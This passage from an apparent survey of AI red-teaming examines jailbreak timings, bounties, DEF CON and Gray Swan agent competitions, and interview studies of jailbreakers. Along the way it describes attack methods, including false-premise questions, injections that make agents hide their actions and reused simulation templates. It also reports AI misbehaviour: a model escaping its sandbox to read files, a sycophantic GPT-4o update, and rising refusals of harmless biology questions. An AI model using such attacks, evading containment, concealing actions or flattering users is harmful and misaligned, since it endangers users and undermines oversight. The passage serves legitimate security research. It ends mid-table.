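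Anyone can download Phi-3 and run it without a filter, so Microsoft had to rely on training for protection. Over the rounds, the models improved on a range of safety benchmarks, and the red team got fewer harmful replies from the trained model than from the one without safety training. This is decent evidence that the whole cycle worked, but weak evidence about the red team's part in it, because no comparison model went through the same number of training rounds without the red team's reports. The twenty-round experiment by Wallace and colleagues had such comparison groups, so it provides stronger evidence on this question, even though its model was far simpler.

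*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations by the same red team at Microsoft. The team found that simple attacks often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and that the weak point was sometimes outside the model. In one video-processing product, an outdated piece of ordinary software gave attackers a way to reach internal systems, which the team would have missed if it had only typed messages to the model.

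Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect any number of break-fix rounds to make a system unbreakable. They propose making an attack take more time and other resources than its result is worth to the attacker. This is a sensible goal, and it makes time to find more important, since time is a large part of what an attacker spends. But their paper doesn't report how long attacks took before and after repairs. It describes five cases in detail out of more than 80 operations, and readers can't know how typical these are. Companies have reasons to publish failures they have fixed and withhold those they haven't. Some of these reasons are good, since describing an unfixed flaw helps attackers.

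### Experts on dangerous knowledge

Only a specialist can judge some dangerous answers, such as instructions for growing a virus. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes testing by such specialists, which Anthropic estimates takes 100 or more hours with the model in each subject. In the test project, leading biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months testing whether Anthropic's model could help someone acquire or design a biological weapon.

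The experts first decided what would count as dangerous. One alarming sentence usually isn't enough, because causing harm would take many accurate pieces of information that fit together. Anthropic taught the experts to jailbreak the model and gave them a secure version without the monitoring that its public products had. The model sometimes produced accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge. This was infrequent in most of the areas they studied but more common in others, and larger models showed signs of being more capable. Anthropic judged the overall effect small at the time but growing fast.

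Anthropic then adjusted the model's training so that it could better distinguish harmful uses of biology from harmless ones, and added filters that made it harder to collect a whole chain of expert-level answers. It put both changes into its public model and built automated tests from what the experts had learned. Anthropic reported that the training changes "meaningfully" reduced harmful outputs, but it gave no figure and didn't mention the experts attacking the repaired model, so the public account doesn't show a complete cycle of attack, repair and retesting.

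Spread over six months, 150 hours comes to about six hours a week for the whole group, which is modest for such a serious question. By the end, Anthropic had a longer list of experiments it wanted to run than when it started. It withheld the details because they were sensitive, and said it was sharing findings with governments and other developers. Withholding them was probably right, but it means outsiders cannot check the conclusions. Anthropic recommended setting up independent organisations to do this kind of testing.

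### How long a government expert needs

Governments have since taken on some of that work. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has studied more than 30 leading AI systems since 2023. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across a range of forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. A jailbreak counts only if the answers it extracts are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. This standard is much stricter than Meta's, which required only a single violating reply, so the two sets of times aren't comparable.

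UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two unnamed systems released six months apart. Davies (2025), also of UK AISI, compared different kinds of request on a single model in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

| System | Kind of request | Expert time to jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Leading system, 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Leading system released six months later | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
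| One model in the talk | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |

By the time of the report, the testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system, so the roughly fortyfold rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours measures delay. The 7-hour figure also applies to biology, one of the most heavily defended subjects. Though accurate, it would be misleading if a developer quoted it alone to describe the whole product, since the same model could be jailbroken in 10 minutes on other subjects. Davies estimated that models whose parameters anyone can download were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

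UK AISI found only a weak relationship between how capable models are and how well they resist attacks. It compared scores on a hard science test with success rates from a public attack competition. The R² was 0.097, meaning that differences in ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. The institute thinks most of the variation reflects how much work developers put into their safeguards. A more capable model can even be easier to attack, for example if it understands a language that the weaker model monitoring it doesn't.

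### How much of the delay is the tester

The fortyfold figure is uncertain because it compares only one search on each system, and luck strongly affects how long a single search takes. If a tester has the same chance of success in every minute of a search, then searches of 10 minutes and 7 hours are compatible with a true ratio between the average times of anywhere from about 1 to about 1,600. Repeating the searches with more testers would narrow this range considerably.

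The attacks used are further evidence that the difference was real. The tester who broke the earlier system used a weakness that was already public, while the later system required a new attack. But the 10 minutes didn't include the time someone had already spent discovering the public weakness, so time to find depends partly on what attackers in general know when the test begins.

The time needed to develop an attack also depends on who is testing. UK AISI expects a novice to take far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack. Its own staff have attacked one system after another and have presumably improved. If so, an increase in the time they need understates how much stronger the safeguards have become, because more skilled attackers are now taking longer. But switching to a less experienced tester could produce the same increase even if the safeguards had not improved.

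Access also affects how quickly testers find failures. For tests of its biological safeguards in 2025, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes, its internal policies, model versions with some safeguards removed and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off individual defences so that testers could study the others. An ordinary attacker would have none of this help. Government experts may therefore report shorter times than equally skilled criminals would need, although criminals can keep trying for longer than a test lasts.

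*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get a model's help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI reports attacking four leading models under identical conditions and finding that the costs differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Because every model was tested under the same conditions, the ranking depends less on who happened to test which one.

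However, according to Penligent, a security company citing OpenAI's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 was released, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The difference from FAR.AI's results has at least two possible explanations. The repairs may have made the released model harder to attack, or the government testers may have been more skilled or had more access. The published figures can't distinguish between these explanations, which have very different implications for users.

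### From a finding to a repair

Governments now regularly test some developers' models. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of an OpenAI post, reports that UK AISI attacked the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 weekly from May 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which could operate a computer for its user, and demonstrated an attack that got past its protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

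Adaptation this fast may not be typical, because a weakness in what the model has learned may take longer to repair than a flaw in the software around it. Fast repairs can also be narrow, as with GPT-5.6, where testers kept finding universal jailbreaks in successive rounds.

SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, published an unusually clear timeline of a slower kind of repair in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received access to OpenAI's model on October 26 and tested several versions, including one with the separate biological filters switched off. Its testers expected the model to refuse dangerous requests without the filters, as earlier models had. Instead, the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading the screening meant to catch dangerous biological orders.

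SecureBio sent its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test, SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and the model came out on November 17. The versions with all their production safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so ordinary users would probably not have run into the weakness, and a team that tested only the finished product would not have found it. The weakness mattered because it left the filters as the only working layer of defence.

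The report shows that outside testing led to a change before release, and few published accounts document such a change with dates. It is less clear how broad the change was. On the same test, the model went from rarely refusing to always refusing. It may have regained a general caution about screening, or OpenAI may have corrected a narrow gap that this test happened to cover. Trying attacks of a different design on the new version would help to show which explanation is right.

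### When everything changes between versions

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, appears much harder to attack than earlier models. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They found more for GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak for Astra that met the company's severity criteria.

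These three results shouldn't be read as a trend, because the testers differed and the standard for success may have differed too. OpenAI counted an attack against Astra only if it unlocked forbidden behaviour and left the model able to do the task well. This standard is reasonable, since a jailbreak that makes the model incompetent is of little use to a criminal, but a lesser failure could still concern a user. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software attacks, and the company says it put defences in place against them.

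The safeguards also changed in several ways at once. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that look for signs of cyber abuse in the model's internal activity, and improved its defences against universal jailbreaks found by automated testing. For Astra, it then introduced new training methods, made its safeguards better at connecting information across conversations, and set stricter limits for accounts that looked risky. Even if Astra is as robust as it seems, the reported results can't show which of these changes helped most, or whether some were unnecessary. For others to learn that, OpenAI would need to test versions that each leave out one change, and publish the results.

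Comparisons with an older model can also be unfair if the test prompts were written to beat older models. On one set of biological attack prompts, Astra refused 97.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8%. OpenAI explains that attacking models had written these prompts specifically to get past earlier GPT models, so Sol was almost bound to score badly. A new model can look good on such a test partly because nobody has yet written prompts to beat it. To reduce this problem, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used in Astra's training.

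SecureBio's test of Astra showed a smaller gain. With its safeguards, the model refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%, an increase that biologists with legitimate questions might well notice.

### What the 2026 system cards leave out

Ahmad and colleagues suggested in 2024 that developers could disclose which versions they tested and when, what categories of risk they covered, who did the testing, and examples that influenced decisions. The list didn't include human hours, which publications still often omit. OpenAI's passage on the four private organisations that attacked Astra describes their access and how OpenAI scored their findings, but doesn't name them or give the number of people, hours or rounds involved. A finding of no serious jailbreaks would be more reassuring after 2,000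 hours of work than after 20.

OpenAI discloses more about computing time than about human hours. It estimates that one part of its automated testing used 200,000 GPU-hours, or about 23 years on a single chip, and notes that the total is higher. Companies can easily get computing time from their own records, which may partly explain the difference. But the contractors who attack models usually record or bill their hours too, so collecting those figures is probably not the main obstacle to publishing them.

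According to SC Media's report on Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, a public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find, drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work. Participants found two jailbreaks that worked only on particular tasks, but they found no universal jailbreak.

The testers found no universal jailbreak, but the number of hours they spent gives a rough idea of how long finding one would take. If people like these found universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of about one every 330 hours, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours would be only about 5%. The average time for this group was therefore probably longer than 330 hours, though an expert would not necessarily need as long. The totals work out to 100 attempts an hour, or one every 36 seconds, which suggests that many attempts were small variations on others or came from scripts.

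Developers sometimes disclose a surprising finding but say very little about how it arose. In its summary of risks from Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic mentions that an outside testing partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and said it disclosed it for transparency. The disclosure is welcome, but outside testing should reduce the need to rely on a developer's own severity ratings.

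Other researchers have started to examine the system cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* introduces a Norwegian research centre's comparison of cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which looked at how transparent the cards were and how far outsiders could verify them. Such a comparison can reveal that a card omits the number of hours spent testing, but not that a company ran a test and left it out entirely. Statistical methods can't correct for results that outsiders don't know exist.

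### Microsoft widens the group of testers

Company red teams also have gaps that more hours wouldn't fill, because their members don't speak every language or know every field. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* argues that finding many high-risk failures requires specialist, multilingual or regional knowledge that no single internal team can fully supply. In July 2026 Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) to help fill these gaps.

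Through the alliance, Microsoft has funded 18 university laboratories on six continents and is building a separate network of specialists who can take part directly in red teaming. The university funding has no conditions, so researchers don't have to test Microsoft's products or produce particular results. This protects their independence to some extent, although Microsoft chose which laboratories to fund.

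*Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports a $25,000 gift to the University of Washington laboratory, and NYU (2026) announced the same amount for its Alignment Research Group. If all 18 gifts were this size, they would total $450,000. A gift of $25,000 would pay for only part of a researcher's year, so it is better understood as support for work already under way than as funding for a testing programme.

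The specialist network is closer to ordinary red teaming and could improve coverage more. A tester in Chennai may notice a harmful reply in Tamil that an English-speaking team would miss, and a specialist in industrial control systems may recognise a dangerous answer that looks harmless to a general tester. Microsoft's announcement does not give the network's size or testing hours, or commit to publishing what its members find.

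## Public competitions, bug bounties and failures found after release

Microsoft chooses who joins its specialist network, but a developer can also let almost anyone attack a model and pay only those who succeed. A bug bounty pays for each flaw that meets a set standard, while a competition ranks attackers and divides a prize pool among the best. Both attract people a company might not think to hire. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the top attacker on one large competition platform was a lawyer from Melbourne.

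The organiser of a public competition gives up control over who does the work and what they work on. A few skilled people may produce most of the useful findings, and contestants work on whatever earns the most points. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes an attempt to steer contestants with bonus points for levels that few other teams had solved. Without such a bonus, contestants have an incentive to repeat attacks that already work, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did when the company paid them by the set.

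### DEF CON 2023

The Generative Red Team Challenge took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. In a White House statement, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) described it as the first public event of its kind. One of the organisers recalls in AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* that developers lost interest after ChatGPT came out, when people were already posting its failures online, and that by the end of January the organisers had decided to cancel the event. White House support and a successful trial with students revived it. The developers took part on the understanding that the models would be anonymous and that disclosure would wait six months.

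Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight models, according to the organisers' summary reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Each session lasted 50 minutes, according to CyberScoop's report from the event, *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*. Contestants picked challenges from a board, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, and submitted conversations for grading.

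The Washington Post's *Hackers Competed To Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses. Here’s What They Found* (2024) gives the results for 2,702 submissions. Graders accepted 76% of the submissions meant to show faulty maths, 61% of those meant to show false geography and 45% of those meant to show false legal information. They accepted only 20% of the attempts to make a chatbot excuse human rights violations.

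Contestants made only about one submission for every six conversations, and presumably submitted the ones they thought had worked. So the 76% measures how often graders agreed with contestants who believed they had caught a mistake, not how often the chatbots got their sums wrong.

The contest's most useful finding was that asking a question with a false assumption in it worked much better than telling a model to ignore its previous instructions. That trick, then the best known, failed all 580 times. One contestant asked how Qatar's position as the biggest iron producer affected the world economy, and the chatbot described the country's large ore reserves, although Qatar is not a significant producer. The finding matters beyond deliberate attacks because ordinary users ask questions like this by accident.

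The event also showed how much work grading takes. At a rehearsal at Howard University, the organisers kept up by using about one grader for every five contestants. At that ratio, they would have needed about 40 graders at DEF CON whenever all 200 laptops were in use. AI Village concluded that final grades needed more than one person, partly because the organiser lacked the cultural background to judge some submissions.

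Accepted conversations averaged 8.68 turns, compared with 10.29 for all conversations. Contestants stop when they succeed, so successful conversations would tend to be shorter even if persistence helped. The difference could therefore still be consistent with the finding by Xu and colleagues that each further message raised the odds of an unsafe reply. The organiser recommends limiting the number of turns in easier challenges so that contestants have to try many different ideas instead of persisting with one.

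The event was a slow source of fixes. The public report appeared about eight months later, and its data did not label the models by developer. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied complete systems with extra filters. Outsiders therefore could not use the results to compare the companies or track fixes.

The 2024 event changed what counted as a finding. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes the event as less flashy and more procedural, with less emphasis on one-off prompts. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that a panel from the developer of OLMo, an open language model, paid contestants who showed that the model's documentation needed changing. A single bad reply is weak evidence under this rule, because the documentation may already cover occasional bad replies. Contestants therefore had a reason to show that a problem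 was systematic, which is harder but more useful to the people fixing it.

### Four weeks of attacks on agents

By 2025 the main targets were agents, models that can take actions such as sending email, running code or buying things. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, ran a competition to attack them from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with sponsorship from UK AISI and several developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 anonymous models and got them to break their rules more than 62,000 times. Each of the 44 scenarios had a rule to break, such as one forbidding a medical clerk to reveal another patient's records. The scenarios came in four weekly waves, which introduced new tasks and new agent abilities. The paper doesn't describe any repairs to the models between waves, so this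 was a single round of attacks rather than a repeated cycle of attack and repair.

The prize pool of $171,800 works out to about 10 cents per attempt, or $2.80 per successful attack, because most contestants earned little or nothing. By comparison, Anthropic's crowdworkers earned at least $1.50 per conversation in 2022, whether or not the attack worked.

The competition's success rate depends on whether it is measured by attempt, session or scenario. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The paper reports an average of 12.7% per user session, which is presumably higher because a session can contain several attempts. Contestants eventually got every model to break every kind of rule they tested, so the rate by scenario was 100%.

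Attacks hidden in outside material, such as a web page or a log file, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The agent has to read this material to do its job, and it has trouble reading instructions there without following them.

Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks as a benchmark and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, most models failed in nearly all scenarios. These rates are much higher than 3.4% because the benchmark leaves out failed attempts. They are closer to what a criminal with a collection of proven attacks could achieve.

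Many attacks also transferred, working on models other than the one they were written for. In a talk, Zou (*Current State of AI Agent Security*) put the share at 15% to 50%. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses, and attacks that beat the more robust models usually beat the weaker ones too. Transfer can distort a comparison between models. OpenAI's o3 was added late, after contestants had spent weeks perfecting their attacks on other models, and the researchers warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it.

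The scoring rewarded the total number of breaks, as well as speed and being first. This gave people a reason to find one template and apply it everywhere, and some did. A single template worked in 58% of the scenarios on one Google model, with only the harmful request changed. That is a serious weakness and worth finding, but this reuse also means that the 62,000 successful breaks came from far fewer than 62,000 ideas.

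### Attacks that the user never sees

Gray Swan's next large competition focused on attacks hidden in outside material, known as indirect prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, also required attacks to make the agent hide what it had done. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. Text in a marketing message makes the agent mark a contract deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline.

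The researchers built 41 scenarios. Eighteen involved tools such as email or home controls, 15 involved programming and 8 involved operating a computer screen. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action and a judge model scored whether its final reply concealed the attack. The competition drew 464 people, who made 271,588 attempts on 13 models for a share of $40,000. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded.

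Every model failed at least once, but the models differed widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest and Claude Opus 4.5 the strongest.

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| Scenarios broken at least once | 37 of 37 | 13 of 37 |
| Share of saved attacks that worked when rerun | 45% | 2.5% |

The last row comes from a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks, with up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. Dziemian and colleagues reran all of them on nearly every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, never worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks found on the strongest model therefore seem more useful than attacks found on a weak one, although an hour of work produces fewer of them.

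This also makes the benchmark easy for strong models. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5, and most of the rest had succeeded against models that simpler tricks could beat. Opus 4.5 failed on about 67 attacks in the rerun. Since attacks on the Claude models worked again at least half the time, those 44 probably account for a third or more of its failures. A benchmark with an equal number of attacks from each model would have given Opus 4.5 a considerably higher failure rate.

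The number of successes against each model rose roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts and didn't level off. But the researchers removed only exact duplicates, so an old attack with one word changed counted as a new success. The steady rise could have come from people finding new weaknesses or reusing old ones, so it doesn't show that contestants were far from running out of failures to find. Counting distinct methods over time would separate these possibilities.

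The researchers found some evidence that participants reused attacks. They identified five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios. The largest family, which presented the task to the agent as a simulation, had 63 attacks and worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Four people wrote all the attacks in four of the five families. As in Anthropic's experiment, the crowd's results depended heavily on a few people, whom nobody could have identified beforehand.

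### From contest rates to everyday risk

Opus 4.5's failure rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower than the 0.5% measured in the competition. Few real attackers know as much as the contestants, who could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues also asked companies to switch off the extra filters that some of them apply by default. But each attack had only one chance to work, while a real attacker may be able to manipulate an agent over several steps.

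Everyday risk also depends on how often agents meet attacks, which competitions don't measure. As an invented example, suppose a company runs 100,000 agents, each agent reads 1,000 outside items a day, and one item in 10,000 contains an attack. The agents would meet 10,000 attacks a day, and at a success rate of 0.5%, 50 would succeed. But a competent criminal would test attacks first and send only the ones that worked. Proven attacks on the most robust models worked again about half the time, and at that rate 5,000 would succeed each day. A competition's average includes everyone's failed experiments, so it can understate how often a careful attacker would succeed.

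Repeated attempts also make a large difference. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, in which the success rate against Opus 4.5 was 4.7% for a single attempt, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The lower figure suggests that the model fails quickly in some scenarios and withstands 100 attempts in others. A list of the scenarios in which it fails would be more useful to a developer than any of the averages.

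### Recurring rounds and the 2026 relaunch

A fixed benchmark soon goes out of date because real adversaries keep adapting to their targets. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US government's AI testing centre, gives this as a reason to hold competitions. Dziemian and colleagues point to defences with a reported attack success rate of 0% until Nasr and colleagues used attacks that adapted to them.

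Gray Swan therefore made the injection competition a regular event. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and then April, June, July and August. Each round was meant to use new scenarios and the latest models. Developers receive the attacks on their own models, so they can use the rounds in a cycle of attack and repair. But if both the scenarios and the models change, a lower attack success rate in August than in June could mean safer models or harder scenarios. Reusing a few secret scenarios in every round would help distinguish the two.

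The attacks are also reused in other tests, as the shoe shop reused its saved tests, but on a much larger scale. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of test results, draws on 19 competitions and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. Its benchmark questions are private to keep them out of training data.

Newer models do much better on such tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the chance of an attack succeeding within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan injection benchmark fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios when it ran in Anthropic's own software, though a model with a true failure rate of 2% could plausibly do the same.

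A public challenge in June 2026 drew about 6,000 attempts at prompt injection, all of which failed. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about these attacks, agreed that training had made the attacks much harder. He still advised against using a model anywhere that an injection could cause irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated method might get through. This seems right, because 6,000 failed attempts by people of ordinary skill would be weak evidence about what a more skilled attacker could do, whether they came from 6,000 people or a smaller group.

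Finding the exceptional attackers has become harder. Kahn reports that when Gray Swan opened its platform in September 2024, clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. Attacks on agents now require more technical skill, and Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, says fewer people are both able and willing to make them. The platform's community has stayed at about 15,000 people, but he thinks it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep them involved.

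Gray Swan relaunched the platform on October 20, 2026, with beginners' challenges, training certificates and a route into paid testing work. It also opened its largest competition so far, on indirect prompt injection, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. New scenarios were due each week until November 2. The targets were agents running in software that companies ship, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, so the results should be closer to what users face. Contestants may use AI agents only if a person directs them, and Gray Swan bans people who let an agent run out of control.

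The prize pool was more than seven times that of the earlier injection competition. Sponsors may have raised it because failures are harder to find, or because agents now do more valuable work and their failures do more damage. Either way, models change every few weeks, so a competition that needs more money to attract fewer qualified people can't be the only way to test them.

### A bounty on a single defence

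Competitions that cover dozens of scenarios spread people's effort thinly. In 2025 Anthropic instead paid outsiders to attack one defence, its Constitutional Classifiers. These are filters trained on examples that a model generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The company wanted to know whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak for questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

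*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a first test with invited attackers. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to win rewards of up to $15,000. To win, they had to use one jailbreak to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody succeeded. But this early version refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical, so Anthropic built a lighter one.

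Anthropic then opened the new version to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes eight levels, each with a question that contestants had to get the model to answer. Anthropic reported that 339 participants sent more than 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

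The public beat a different filter from the one the invited attackers had faced, and Anthropic had deliberately made the public's filter less strict. Luck could also explain why the public succeeded and the invited attackers didn't. If a universal jailbreak took 3,700 hours to find on average, a group that spent 3,000 hours would still find none about 44% of the time.

By the same arithmetic, the 1,000-hour bounty on Claude Fable 5 would have had about a 76% chance of finding no universal jailbreak even if the model's defences were only as strong as the 2025 filter. The bounty therefore provides little evidence that Fable 5 was harder to jailbreak than the 2025 system, though Fable 5 may well have been.

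A bounty with such a narrow target is good for answering one question, but it gave participants little reason to report other problems. A report that the filter blocked a chemistry student's homework, or that the model gave bad medical advice, would not have earned them anything.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Some failures would be hard to turn into a contest. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was much too eager to please, a failure researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. Users did not have to attack the model to get these replies.

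OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. People often like being agreed with, so these ratings can favour flattery. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The scores on its standard tests looked good. A small group of users tried the new version, and their behaviour suggested that they liked it. OpenAI also had experts talk to the model at length. Some reported that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically identify sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether a model could launch measured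 it.

OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers despite the experts' vague unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The release began on April 24 and finished the next day. By April 27 the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On April 28 it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

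More red teamers might not have prevented this. The experts had noticed a problem, even if they couldn't name it, and the company released the model anyway. The trial with users was misleading, because the failure itself made people rate the model more highly. User ratings had also helped to cause the failure.

A competition would probably have missed it too. Judges need a rule that a single conversation can break, and one overly kind reply to a mediocre poem breaks no obvious rule. The harm came from the same tendency appearing across a product with about 500 million weekly users, some of whom were asking about much more serious matters.

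OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let some users try new versions early and give feedback, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when the evidence was only qualitative and the metrics looked good. The last promise is probably the most important, since a new kind of failure is likely to appear first as an expert's vague complaint, before anyone has built a test for it.

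## Interviews, surveys and field studies of red teamers

Researchers have interviewed red teamers, surveyed them and watched them work to learn why they choose particular attacks and what the work is like. Experiments and competitions record which attacks people tried and how many worked, but they reveal little about these questions. Most of the interview, survey and field studies are small, and their participants volunteered or were recruited through personal contacts, so the studies can show that a practice or experience occurs among red teamers but not how common it is.

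### People who attacked chatbots for fun

For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They began with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The group included software engineers, professors, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Nearly all were men. The researchers approached twelve people who weren't, but only four agreed. Interviews averaged 57 minutes. The researchers asked people to demonstrate an attack on screen because it's hard to describe a skill from memory.

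Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun, though many also worried about the harm these systems might do. Several compared the work to magic or alchemy because they mixed things without knowing why some combinations worked. The researchers sorted the interviewees' methods into 12 strategies and 35 techniques.

The 28 people didn't come up with this wide range independently. They borrowed heavily from one another, and one of them thought the active group on Twitter numbered a dozen at most. Even a professional team that started with methods from academic research went back to copying Twitter users. Sharing spreads a good attack quickly, but a developer who hires ten of these people may get far fewer than ten separate sets of ideas.

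Most of the red teamers kept no organised record of their prompts or the model's replies, though many thought they should. Most failed attempts were therefore lost, although developers need them to work out how much of the model red teamers have explored. Those who weren't professional red teamers usually spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. A prompt that worked one day might fail the next because the developer had updated the model, and without a record it's hard to tell a fix from an unlucky attempt.

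People who attack models for fun choose entertaining targets. Some of the interviewees set themselves games, such as getting a chatbot to suggest crimes. Finding slightly wrong advice about housing benefit would be less entertaining, even if the error affected many people.

### Why open instructions lead to similar attacks

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google DeepMind and Google, explains why testers often don't explore widely when they can attack however they like. They drift towards weaknesses that they already know or that are easy to exploit, and rewards for easily recognised harms strengthen the habit. Testers also draw on their own experience, so a group with similar backgrounds will tend to overlook the same things. Hiring more of them produces more attacks, but not necessarily different ones. For example, if the shoe shop had hired fifty more testers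 from the same place, most of them might also have pretended to be the manager.

To address this, the researchers gave every tester different instructions. In January 2024, 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with a company's chatbot. Before each conversation, software filled in a template by randomly choosing which safety rule to break, how aggressively to attack and what kind of ordinary use to imitate, such as looking up information. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target, defined by race, gender or both. Testers chose the topic themselves. Weidinger and colleagues paid for time, so their testers, unlike Anthropic's crowdworkers, earned nothing extra by rushing.

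The researchers placed up to 4,000 conversations from each of four sources on a single map, arranged by how similar their text was, and divided the map into 20 topics to see which ones the attacks covered. The shares below come from adding up the researchers' counts.

| Source of conversations | Three largest topics | Share of conversations in those topics |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowd, 2022 | Help with malicious acts; creative writing and explicit content; crime | 52% |
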